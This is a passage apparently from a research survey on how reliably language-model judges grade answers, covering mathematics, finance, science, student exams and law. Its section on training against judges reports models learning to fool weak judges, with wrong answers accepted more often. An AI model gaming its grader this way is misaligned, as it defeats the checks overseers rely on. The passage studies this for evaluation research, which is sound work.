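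The team used AUC to decide which judges were good enough. The simpler $1/k$ threshold would not have worked for the factual questions, because $1/k$ is close to zero when answers are free text, so any judge that can solve even a few of the questions passes. Measuring AUC requires a sample of answers already marked right or wrong.

### Training against weaker and stronger judges

A judge that supplies the reward in training makes thousands of decisions, compared with a few for a gate, and the model being trained can learn what the judge accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. (This Zhou is not the lead author of *Variation in Verification*.) The answer format suppressed the model's reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. During training, the share of answers it accepted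 as a judge rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

Zhou also tested whether such a judge works out its own answer. If it does, and the candidate doesn't influence it, the judge can accept a wrong answer only when it makes a mistake itself, so $r$ can't exceed $1-c$. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when free to reason, which gives a limit of 7%. But even when told to recompute the answer, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate, it accepted 1.2%.

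The candidate answer must therefore have influenced the judge, as it did when GPT-4 copied another model's working in the MT-Bench experiments. A judge that could solve the problem behaved like a hidden solver only when the prompt forced it to commit to an answer first. Committing first helps only judges that are good enough at solving. On programming problems, it made an 8-billion-parameter judge harder to fool but a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly easier to fool, because most of the smaller judge's own programs were wrong.

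Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that a model learned to exploit its judge sooner when the judge was weaker. The cause could be the judge's own ability or the gap between the judge and the model being trained. Wang (October 2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these two explanations. He trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, using eight judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The judges had no answer key and had to reply yes or no without any working.

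The table shows the seven judges that Wang paired with the smaller model, which solved 33% of the test problems before training. The last column gives the fooled fraction, which is 0 if the judge accepts no more of the wrong answers than before training and 1 if it accepts all of them.

| Judge | AUC before training | Answers accepted, before and after | Model's accuracy after training | Fooled fraction |
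| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 9% | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% | 0.37 |

None of the judges made the model measurably better at mathematics, and the weakest ones made it much worse. Across the twelve pairings of model and judge, those with a higher starting AUC tended to have a lower fooled fraction (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family of judges, the larger judge was harder to fool. Size mattered less across families, since the fooled fraction for judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

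The gap in ability between judge and model didn't predict how quickly training fooled the judge. By Wang's measure, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was further ahead of the 0.5-billion-parameter model than the 7-billion-parameter judge was of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. If the gap determined how long a judge lasted, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have lasted at least as long as the larger one. Instead, its fooled fraction passed one half after about 26 training steps, compared with 90 for the larger judge. This favours the judge's own ability as the explanation, but Wang notes that twelve pairings are too few to separate the effects of ability and gap statistically. The only judge smaller than the model it graded was about as good at solving the problems, so the study barely tests judges weaker than the models they grade.

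The judges weren't the only reason for the lack of progress. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, but the smaller one's gain of 2.2 points could have been due to chance. For the smaller model, the training itself may have been too weak or too short.

Most of the wrong answers that fooled the judges were fluent solutions with a faulty plan or an arithmetic error. The best judge accepted one solution that correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. A judge that worked out its own total would probably have noticed the error, but these judges had no opportunity to do so.

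### When a judge can beat its own solving

The most serious objection to the hidden-solver model is that a judge with a rubric or a quick check can often grade an answer without solving the question. Zhou and colleagues argue that researchers should study checking as an ability in its own right, because developers who always choose the strongest solver as a judge may be paying for ability they don't need.

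Sun and colleagues' data support the objection on some questions. When a hidden solver gets a question wrong, it either prefers the wrong candidate, because it made the same mistake, or finds that neither candidate matches its answer and has to guess, so it can't be right more than half the time on such questions. Sun and colleagues' judges were right on 46% of them in GPQA, which is within that limit, but on 57% in MMLU-Pro and 74% in MATH. Successful second attempts may explain some of the excess, but probably not all.

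Chen and colleagues anticipate this objection and exclude such cases from their model. This is a fair limit, but it makes the formula harder to use, because a developer may not know in advance which questions allow an easy check. MATH problems, for example, have single right answers and come without rubrics, so the model appears to cover them.

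## Specialist facts: finance and science questions with and without a reference answer

Judges can rarely use quick checks on specialist facts, as they sometimes can in mathematics. Suppose a business leases telephones for its sales staff for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year. Under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases, the business may spread the cost of low-value items such as telephones evenly over the lease. The total is $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the accounts for the year to 31 December 2023 include nine months' cost, which is $7,875. A judge that doesn't know the rule can check the division, but not whether the business may spread the cost evenly.

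This question comes from BFF-Bench (the Business and Finance Fundamentals Benchmark), which Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) built for *No Free Labels*, a study of how well judges grade correctness. Each of its 160 questions took about an hour to create. Finance specialists wrote the reference answers and checked each one at least twice. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people labelled each of the 1,200 answers, counting an answer as incorrect if it contained any mistake. The study excludes the 13% of answers on which the labellers reached no clear verdict, so the most debatable cases are missing.

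Five of the six models also served as judges. They could reason before deciding, and the team took a majority vote over five runs. In the pairwise test, one answer was correct and the other incorrect. The judge had no reference answer, one it had written itself, or one written by a person. The table shows each judge's kappa with the human labels, where 0 is chance, separately for questions the judge had answered correctly ("solved") and incorrectly ("failed"):

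| Judge | Solved, no reference | Solved, own reference | Solved, human reference | Failed, no reference | Failed, own reference | Failed, human reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
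| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

If the correct answer comes first in half the pairs, accuracy is (1 + κ)/2, where κ is the kappa score. When it used its own reference, GPT-4o therefore picked the correct answer about 93% of the time on questions it had solved and about 58% on questions it had failed.

The overall score doesn't show this difference. Using its own reference answers raised GPT-4o's F1, which combines precision with the share of correct answers found, from 0.82 to 0.86 over all pairs, but lowered it from 0.62 to 0.54 on the questions it had failed. The overall score still rose because GPT-4o had solved most of the questions, and its gain on those outweighed the loss.

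Questions that a model fails tend to be hard, but this explains only a small part of the drop. Answers to hard questions may be difficult to follow even for a judge that has the solution. With the human references, however, GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it had failed rose to 0.83 and Llama's to 0.92, so both could follow the answers when they had a correct one for comparison.

Some of the drop probably comes from the choice of candidate answers. The judges had written some of these answers themselves, so when a judge had failed a question, its own wrong answer could appear in the pairs. Any reference it wrote could easily contain the same mistake. Such shared errors might also explain why Phi-4 scored slightly below chance.

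The judges generally agreed less with the labels when they graded one answer at a time. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it had solved and 0.16 on those it had failed. Human references raised these figures to 0.59 and 0.81.

### What makes a reference useful

GPT-4 wrote the reference answers that reduced its failures in the MT-Bench mathematics test. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 mathematics and reasoning references and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gives the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 instead of 3 because GPT-4 dropped a minus sign.

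To measure the harm, the team gave judges references that contained mistakes, and the judges then rejected many correct answers. Irrelevant references didn't have this effect, presumably because judges can identify them as irrelevant. A slightly wrong reference can therefore be worse than none. The prompt made this more likely by stating that the reference was always correct. GPT-4o still overruled the reference several times, and was the only judge the team saw do so. In one case, the reference had swapped the definitions of two American retirement products, and GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and accepted the correct answer.

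The reference's correctness mattered more than who wrote it. Most of the disadvantage of GPT-4o's references compared with human-written ones disappeared when people had first confirmed that GPT-4o's were correct. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that developers can have a model draft the references if a person checks them.

A weaker judge with a good reference can also beat a stronger judge with a poor one. When grading single answers, Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own references. When comparing pairs of answers, the two performed about equally, with F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.86.

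With a reference, a judge only has to compare two texts, so a good reference can make up for weaker knowledge. Suppose a strong judge gives the right verdict 97% of the time with a correct reference and 50% of the time with a wrong one. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly. If the references the strong judge writes itself are also correct 68% of the time, its accuracy is 0.68 × 0.97 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 82%. A weaker judge that compares texts with 90% accuracy would do better if given correct references.

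The comparison still takes some skill. Sun and colleagues' small judges made mistakes even with the true answer in the prompt. Krumdick and colleagues also tried picking whichever answer was more similar to the human reference, using embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The best embedding model reached a kappa of only 0.35. A wrong answer to the lease question could share nearly every word with the reference and differ in one figure.

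The results with human references probably make the judges look somewhat more reliable than they are. The labellers saw the same references and were told to treat them as correct, so an error in a reference would have misled both the labellers and the judge without lowering their agreement. One reference, for example, wrongly uses a property value of $550,744,249 where the question gives $550,750,000, although the difference is too small to change the final percentage.

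### Graduate science and planted errors

In 2024, open judges could barely grade graduate-level science. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced KUDGE, a benchmark in Korean and English. Each of its pairs contains a correct and an incorrect answer written by the same model. The easier pairs come from the MMLU subjects of college physics, college mathematics, high-school chemistry and high-school geography, and the hard pairs come from 99 GPQA questions.

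In English, the four open judges scored between 72% and 83% on the easier pairs and between 41% and 65% on the hard ones. Guessing gives 50%, and with 99 pairs the standard error is about 5 points, so only the best judge, Llama 3.1 405B, clearly beat guessing on the hard pairs.

The four reward models did far worse on the same hard pairs, scoring between 10% and 34%. Son and colleagues suggest that these models were too small for such difficult questions. But a model that scores 10% chooses the wrong answer very consistently, so unless there is a mistake in the data, it must be responding to some feature that the wrong answers share.

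Newer judges such as GPT-6 Astra have since done far better on the graduate-level science pairs in PPE.

Judges can miss a factual error even when they know enough to spot it. Son and colleagues inserted false information into Korean answers that people had rated highly, and kept 54 altered answers in which all three reviewers could confirm the error. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded these answers one at a time, each pointed out the error in only nine. Of the 34 errors that altered individual words, GPT-4o found one and Claude found none.

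The judges found many more errors when they saw the altered answer next to the original, with GPT-4o identifying 26 and Claude 32. The original drew attention to the difference without showing which version was true, so the judges must have known many of these facts already. They were still far from reliable. GPT-4o preferred the unaltered answer in 67% of pairs and Claude in 69%. GPT-4o gave invented reasons for its choice in 13 cases and Claude in 16.

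A judge that doesn't know a fact could look it up, but neither of these studies gave its judges a search tool. Zhu, Truong and colleagues found that the results of an outside fact-check helped raters, so search might help. But a search result is a reference that nobody has checked for this question. If the page is out of date or slightly wrong, the judge may reject correct answers, as Krumdick and colleagues' judges did.

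### When a judge's errors fall on one topic

Two judges with the same accuracy can do very different amounts of damage in training, depending on which answers they misjudge. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) investigated this with 814 training runs that taught two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". A model earned 1 point if the grader accepted its answer, 0 if the grader rejected it, and half a point for "I don't know". Answering therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the grader is more likely than not to accept the answer.

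One judge, Qwen3.5-9B, had no reference answer and gave each answer a probability of being correct. With a pass mark of 50%, it accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, so the models learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance then raised the pass mark until the judge accepted only 35% of the answers, which for Llama required a pass mark above 98%.

The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of states that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, and the strict judge rejected 11 of the 12. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected the answer because 96% was below the pass mark.

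Before training, Llama could also name the capitals of 187 former states that were not among the training questions. After training, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them, although it still named the capitals of nearly all present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the capitals it had declined to name right, so training had not erased most of the answers.

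Yue and Vance then took a copy of another strict judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 training answers, by hand. With none of the 12 rejected, Llama refused 31% of the former capitals it had known. With four rejected, it refused 85%, and with all 12 rejected, 97%, so it had generalized from a few rejections to the whole category.

Strictness also caused some of the loss. When the researchers added random rejections to the answer key until Llama said "I don't know" equally often, it refused 50% of the former capitals. Qwen refused 19% in the same test. The rest of the loss came from which answers the judges rejected. When less strict judges accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama still lost 42% and 38% of these capitals with two of the four judges, compared with 4% to 5% with random rejections.

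The problem would barely affect an average score. Eleven wrong verdicts are 1.5% of 750 training questions, so a judge that made no other mistakes would be 98.5% accurate. The trained models' averages don't reveal the problem either. Per 100 new questions, models trained by strict judges refused to give an answer they knew 25.5 times, compared with 26.6 times for models trained with equally strict random rejections. But the refusals of the judge-trained models were concentrated in certain topics. To see this, a developer would have to count errors separately for each kind of question.

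Combining judges didn't help because they rejected the same answers. A majority vote of five judges, set to the same strictness, still rejected ten or eleven of the 12 answers. The two trained models refused 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had previously gotten right.

The experiment also uses judges from 2026 to repeat the comparison between a small judge with a reference answer and a large judge without one. The scores below are for new questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions. A model scores 100 if it answers every question correctly and 50 if it always says "I don't know".

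| Grader used in training | Qwen's score | Llama's score | Former capitals refused by Qwen | Former capitals refused by Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 65.3 | 80.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reference | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with reference | 72.6 | 85.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no reference, lenient | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
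| Qwen3.5-9B, no reference, strict | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |

The 9-billion-parameter judge with a reference answer was about as useful as Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far stronger model, without one. Without a reference answer, the smaller judge was either too lenient for the models to learn much or strict enough to suppress a topic.

Good references also need a grader that can interpret them. On NQ-open, another set of factual questions, the grader was a program that looked for text matching the reference, and it rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers. These errors occurred across all kinds of question. Llama, trained with this grader, learned to refuse 70% of new questions, and its score fell from 61.1 before training to 59.8. When Qwen3.5-9B graded against the same references instead, Llama's score rose to 65.1.

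Training with better graders taught the models very few new facts, correcting only about one more answer per hundred new questions than training on a model's own majority answers. Yue and Vance therefore suggest doing without a judge when the aim is to teach a model when to abstain. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model and rewarded the most common answer if at least 20 agreed, and "I don't know" otherwise. Over six combinations of model and question set, the results averaged 0.2 points below those from training with the answer key. The models declined to answer 9% and 11% of the former-capital questions. The method still needs some true labels, because Qwen was overconfident on one question set and needed a stricter cutoff than 20, which a developer could find only by checking a sample of answers.

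These findings all concern short answers and small models. Yue and Vance found only two categories that the models gave up, and in one attempt with a different task, the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories. It is therefore unclear how common such blind spots are.

### How many true labels can a judge save?

Developers would like experts to label a few answers and a judge to label the rest. Using the judge's verdicts without correction is risky, even for ranking models. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and grades models against its own answers. A model that gets those 80 and ten more right will match the judge on 90 questions, the 80 both get right and the ten both get wrong. A perfect model will match it on only 80 and so rank lower.

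A small set of true labels can correct this kind of bias. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On another 200 answers with true labels, 91% are correct but the judge accepts only 82%. Adding this 9-point difference to the 80% gives a corrected estimate that 89% of the unlabelled answers are correct. The correction is based on only 200 answers, and more verdicts from the judge would not make it more precise without more true labels.

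Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how much labelling such methods can save. The answer depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. To reach the precision that $n$ true labels would give on their own, a developer who also has a judge needs at least

$$n\,(1-\rho^2)$$

true labels, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. The largest possible saving is therefore $\rho^2$. A correlation of 0.9 could save up to 81% of the labels, and a correlation of 0.5 up to 25%.

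By their main theorem, $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are. In that case, the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

A good model makes few mistakes, and a judge with the same error rate makes the same number. If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and a judge's verdicts are 90% accurate, the judge could reach that accuracy by accepting every answer, which would give no information about the model. At best, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers and ten correct ones, so only half of the answers it rejects are wrong. In this best case $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and a developer who would otherwise need 1,000 true labels still needs at least 556. As the judge and the model both approach perfect accuracy, the largest possible reduction in true labels approaches one half.

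Dorner and colleagues usually found smaller savings in tests on MMLU and MT-Bench. The saving rarely exceeded half, and did so only when one of the best models of the time judged a much weaker one.

The limit doesn't apply when judging is easier than answering. If a model gets 60% of its answers right and a judge correctly classifies 90% of both the right and the wrong ones, $\rho^2$ is 0.63, so the judge could save up to 63% of the labels. A reference answer can remove the limit by making the judge more accurate than the model. Somebody has to write or check the reference, but it can then be used to judge every model that answers the question. BFF-Bench needed 160 references, while labelling six models' answers to its questions meant judging 960 answers.

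The theorem also covers only methods that are unbiased whatever the judge's error rates are, and that ignore what each question is about. A method that assumes something about those rates can need fewer labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes this route by building the judge's rates of accepting correct and incorrect answers into the estimate. If a judge accepts a share $t$ of correct answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, and accepts a share $A$ overall, then the share of correct answers is

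$$b = \frac{A-f}{t-f}.$$

If $t$ and $f$ were known exactly, the developer would need no new labels. Usually only a range is known for each. If the judge accepts 80% of a model's answers, $t$ is between 85% and 95%, and $f$ is between 10% and 20%, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 93%. That range is narrow enough to tell a good model from a poor one, but too wide to rank two leading models a few points apart.

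This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the assumed limits replace some of the labels. Those limits usually come from earlier labels on other models or questions, and they may not carry over. GPT-4o's agreement with the human labels fell sharply on questions it couldn't answer, so limits measured on easy questions would be too optimistic for hard ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* includes a version that lets a judge's performance differ between groups of answers. To use it on a problem like the one Yue and Vance found, a developer would first have to suspect that answers about the capitals of former states needed their own group.

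## Proofs, legal opinions and research reports graded against a rubric

A judge can mark a short answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference, but can rarely do this with longer work. A proof can reach the correct result through an invalid step, and a legal opinion can reach a defensible conclusion for bad reasons. Examiners usually mark such work against a rubric that divides the points among the things a good answer should contain. A judge using a rubric must decide which of those things are present, and often how many points a flawed attempt deserves.

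### Marking students' mathematics

Most tests of judges use answers written by language models. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses solutions that high-school students wrote by hand in exams in September and October 2025. Software transcribed the pages, and the team removed any solution whose transcription might mislead a judge. The final set has 16 solutions to each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometric functions, sequences and derivatives. Experts scored every solution step by step.

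The judges received the problem, a reference solution with points for each step, and the student's solution. They had to go through the student's steps before giving a total. For comparison, language models of varying strength, posing as students, wrote another 224 solutions to the same problems, and experts marked those in the same way.

The table shows how often each judge gave exactly the expert's score and how often it was at least two points off. The mean squared error averages the squared differences between the two scores, so it weights large mistakes heavily.

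| Judge | Students: exact score | Students: off by 2 or more | Students: squared error | Models: exact score | Models: off by 2 or more | Models: squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 2.67 | 57.8% | 17.4% | 1.42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 2.96 | 67.6% | 12.8% | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 5.28 | 51.6% | 26.9% | 2.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 7.57 | 37.4% | 43.4% | 7.12 |

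A vague rubric can't explain these errors. A second person marked 50 of the students' solutions without seeing the first scores, gave the same total 82% of the time, and was never two points off. The judges' ability to solve the problems can't explain much either, because they had the reference solution, and language models now solve nearly all high-school mathematics problems.

All four judges did better on model-written solutions than on students' solutions, although the difference was small for DeepSeek-V3.2. Mao and colleagues suggest that students make more varied mistakes, which are unlike the text the judges were trained on. They had a small language model predict each next step in the faulty passages. On a scale from 0 to 1, average predictability was 0.11 for the students' steps and 0.33 for the models' steps. This difference between the two groups doesn't show that judges misgraded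 particular solutions because they were unpredictable.

Untidy presentation seems to matter less. The team rewrote 72 badly graded solutions in a standard format without changing their logic, and Gemini 3 Pro was still at least two points off on 64 of them. Changing the prompt didn't help much either. Telling Gemini to verify the solution before scoring it raised the share of errors of at least two points from 28.7% to 34.8%. When given two marked solutions to the same problem as examples, Gemini and Qwen still gave the exact score less than 40% of the time.

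### Noticing a mistake and knowing what it costs

A judge can give a flawed solution too many points because it misses the flaw, or because it sees the flaw but deducts too few points. Gemini 3 Pro made the second mistake when it graded a student's attempt to simplify a trigonometric function. The student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x, then carried on with the wrong function. Gemini identified the mistake and labelled it a "Major Error", but gave the solution 11 points out of 14, while the expert gave it 2.

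Gemini had applied a common marking convention, under which a student who makes one mistake and then reasons correctly from it loses points only once. The experts thought this mistake invalidated most of what followed. The choice between these conventions isn't a mathematical question, so a judge could understand the solution perfectly and still give a different score from the experts.

The same thing happened with a problem about a geometric sequence, in which each term is a fixed multiple of the one before. The student checked only the first three terms and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini pointed out both faults and took off one point for the first and three for the second. Its final score was 10 out of 14, and the expert's was 5.

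In a third example, the student had worked out that one side of a triangle was 3 and that the other two added up to 6. The student then wrote that all three sides were 3 "by the Law of Cosines", leaving out the algebra, which does work. With a 60° angle opposite the known side, the law gives 9 = 36 − 3ac, so ac = 9, and two numbers that add up to 6 and multiply to 9 must both be 3. Gemini credited the student with this algebra and gave full marks. The expert gave 9 out of 14 because the rubric awarded points for written steps, and the student had skipped these and some others. Here, being able to solve the problem may have led the judge to give a higher mark, since it could fill in the missing steps itself.

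Mao and colleagues sorted the 64 solutions on which Gemini was at least two points off. In 26, the dispute was mostly over how heavily to penalise a mistake in calculation or copying. Another 20 involved gaps in the logic, and 18 involved skipped steps or unusual layout. The logic gaps include both ones Gemini missed and ones it noticed but penalised by the wrong amount, such as the gap in the geometric sequence solution. The team also had a category for valid methods that differ from the reference solution, but no disagreement fell into it.

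A judge that misses errors needs to check more carefully or be better at mathematics, while one that deducts the wrong number of marks for them needs the examiners' marking conventions. The small effect of two marked examples suggests that a judge doesn't learn these conventions easily.

### One overall judge or five narrow ones

If any serious flaw fails the whole solution, the judge doesn't have to decide how many points each flaw should lose. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to IneqMath, a set of Olympiad-level inequality problems. In one simple example, the task is to find the largest constant C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. The answer, 2, is easy to check, but a model could get it by trying a = b = 1, without proving that the inequality holds for other values.

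A solution therefore had to satisfy five judges, each with its own prompt and a narrow task. The team tested them on 80 solutions that people had labelled:

| Judge | What it checks | Model used | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer | Whether the answer equals the reference | GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| Toy cases | Whether a general claim rests on a few examples | o4-mini | 91% |
| Logical gaps | Whether important steps lack a justification | o4-mini | 96% |
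| Approximation | Whether rounded numbers replace exact ones | o1 | 96% |
| Calculation | Whether the arithmetic is right | GPT-4.1 mini | 71% |

The average is 91%. Sheng and colleagues also asked a single judge to check the final answer and all four kinds of flaw at once, and they describe its agreement with the human labels as poor. They conclude that dividing the checks lets language models grade these solutions reliably.

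The direction of this result is probably right, but the 91% overstates how well the system works. The team compared several models for each job on the same 80 solutions and kept one that did well, which favours the specialised judges. The choice of model made a large difference. The logical-gap judge was right 65% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 96% with o4-mini, so a narrow task doesn't make every model a good judge.

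An average over five judges also can't be compared with the accuracy of one overall verdict. If the judges' errors were independent, all five would be right on only 0.91 × 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.71 = 60% of solutions. The combined verdict would be right more often than that, because a solution with two flaws fails even if the judges catch only one of them.

The calculation judge is the weak point. If a pass counts as the positive verdict, its published error rates imply that it passed 22 of the 32 solutions with calculation errors. It copies numerical equations from the solution into Python code and runs the code, so it doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself. But it skips approximate equations and anything that still contains a variable, and it can copy an equation wrongly. In one printed example, a solution claims that 3 + 27/27 + 2/3 = 4, when the sum is 4⅔. The judge's code leaves out the 2/3,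 finds that 3 + 27/27 is indeed 4, and approves the line. (The paper may have misprinted the example, but the error rates point the same way.)

When the five judges graded new solutions, the models scored far lower than they did on final answers alone. Grok 3 mini gave the right final answer to 71.5% of the test problems, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed every judge. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 62.5% and 8.0%. Checking only final answers would have missed nearly all of the flaws the judges found. Judges wrongly failing sound work can't explain much of the gap. On the labelled solutions, each judge passed at least 97% of the work that people considered sound on the point it checked, so a fully sound solution would pass all five about 91% of the time if their errors were independent. But the standard itself is strict. A solution fails if it uses a rounded decimal in any calculation,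 even if the rounding doesn't affect the result.

### Automatic grades on a Polish law exam

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Lawyers who want to join it sit an exam in which they have two hours to write a judgment on a set case. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) had the language models GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik (a Polish open model with 11 billion parameters) write judgments for the 2025 exam. The models had software that searched laws and earlier rulings.

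The official examining committee marked the three texts. GPT-4o then marked them too, using criteria from the committee's own documents and with the correct legal analysis in its prompt. Each cell gives the committee's points, followed by GPT-4o's:

| Criterion | Maximum | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structure of the judgment | 20 | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
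| Legal provisions | 30 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Flow of the argument | 10 | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language | 10 | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total | 100 | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The pass mark was 50. The committee failed all three texts, but GPT-4o passed them all comfortably. GPT-4o also gave them similar scores, placing Bielik's text, which the committee called fit for disqualification, within five points of the best.

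GPT-4o's scores were closest to the committee's on language, at least for the two stronger texts, and furthest from them on the law and the facts. The committee gave no points for legal provisions because the models had cited articles that don't exist, applied real ones to the wrong issue, or only repeated articles from the exam paper. A correct legal analysis helps a judge recognise the right provisions, but it can't list every wrong one. GPT-4o may also have counted a repeated article as matching the analysis, when the committee wanted the article applied to the case.

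Fluent writing probably contributed too. The committee members said that GPT-4.1's text looked like a genuine ruling until they read it closely. Karp and colleagues found that GPT-4o's comments were superficial and barely covered the weaknesses the committee had listed.

The experiment covers only three texts and one judge, a model from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how newer judges would do. But the gaps of 51, 60 and 77 points are far larger than examiners' usual disagreements, and they occurred even though the prompt included the correct analysis. A reference that makes a lease calculation easy to grade helps much less with several pages of argument.

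### Do judges disagree with examiners more than examiners disagree with each other?

Law examiners often disagree, so a language-model judge's distance from one official grade can be misleading. In a 2024 German study by Hufeld, 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams. The highest and lowest grades for an exam differed by an average of 6.5 points on the German scale of 0 to 18.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German law, therefore compared a judge's deviations with those among human graders. It used 45 solutions to 15 cases, with each case solved once by a person working without AI, once by a person using AI and once by a language model. Three reviewers graded each solution without knowing who or what had written it. The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, received the case, a reference solution and a ten-part rubric worth 100 points.

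The judge's scores correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.76, and its agreement with them on whether a solution should pass had a kappa of 0.60. Overall, the judge was about as strict as the reviewers, with an average score within 0.01 points of theirs. But its score for a single solution typically differed from their average by 10.8 points.

The human reviewers also differed from one another, with the highest and lowest of their three scores typically 23.9 points apart. If human scores follow a normal distribution, that spread implies that a fourth reviewer would typically be about 13 points from the average of the other three. On this rough estimate, the judge was as close to the reviewers as another person would be.

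The correlation of 0.76 is less impressive than it looks, because METEOR, an older word-overlap metric like BLEU, correlated with the reviewers' scores at about 0.72. German exam solutions follow a fixed pattern and cite many of the same statutes, so good solutions tend to resemble the reference, and longer ones have more chances to match its wording. The judge could therefore be sorting strong solutions from weak ones mostly by features that need no legal understanding. But Nagl and colleagues found no sign that it was simply rewarding overlap, since it gave solutions with high overlap slightly less credit than the reviewers did.

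They also used a stricter test, devised by Calderon and colleagues, of whether a judge could replace a reviewer. The test sets aside one reviewer at a time and compares how close that reviewer's scores and the judge's are to the remaining reviewers' scores. The judge wins if its scores are at least as close, after a small allowance in its favour, and the result is statistically significant. It passes the test if it wins against at least half of the reviewers.

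On the human-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each won against three of the five reviewers and passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each won against two, one too few to pass, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a large Qwen3.5 model each won against one at most. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate runs from 15% to 95%, and the researchers call the result promising but not established.

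On solutions written by language models, GPT-5.4-mini won against no one, and the other five judges also did worse. With only 15 of these solutions, any win was less likely to reach significance. But the correlation with the reviewers also fell, from 0.76 on human-written solutions to 0.64.

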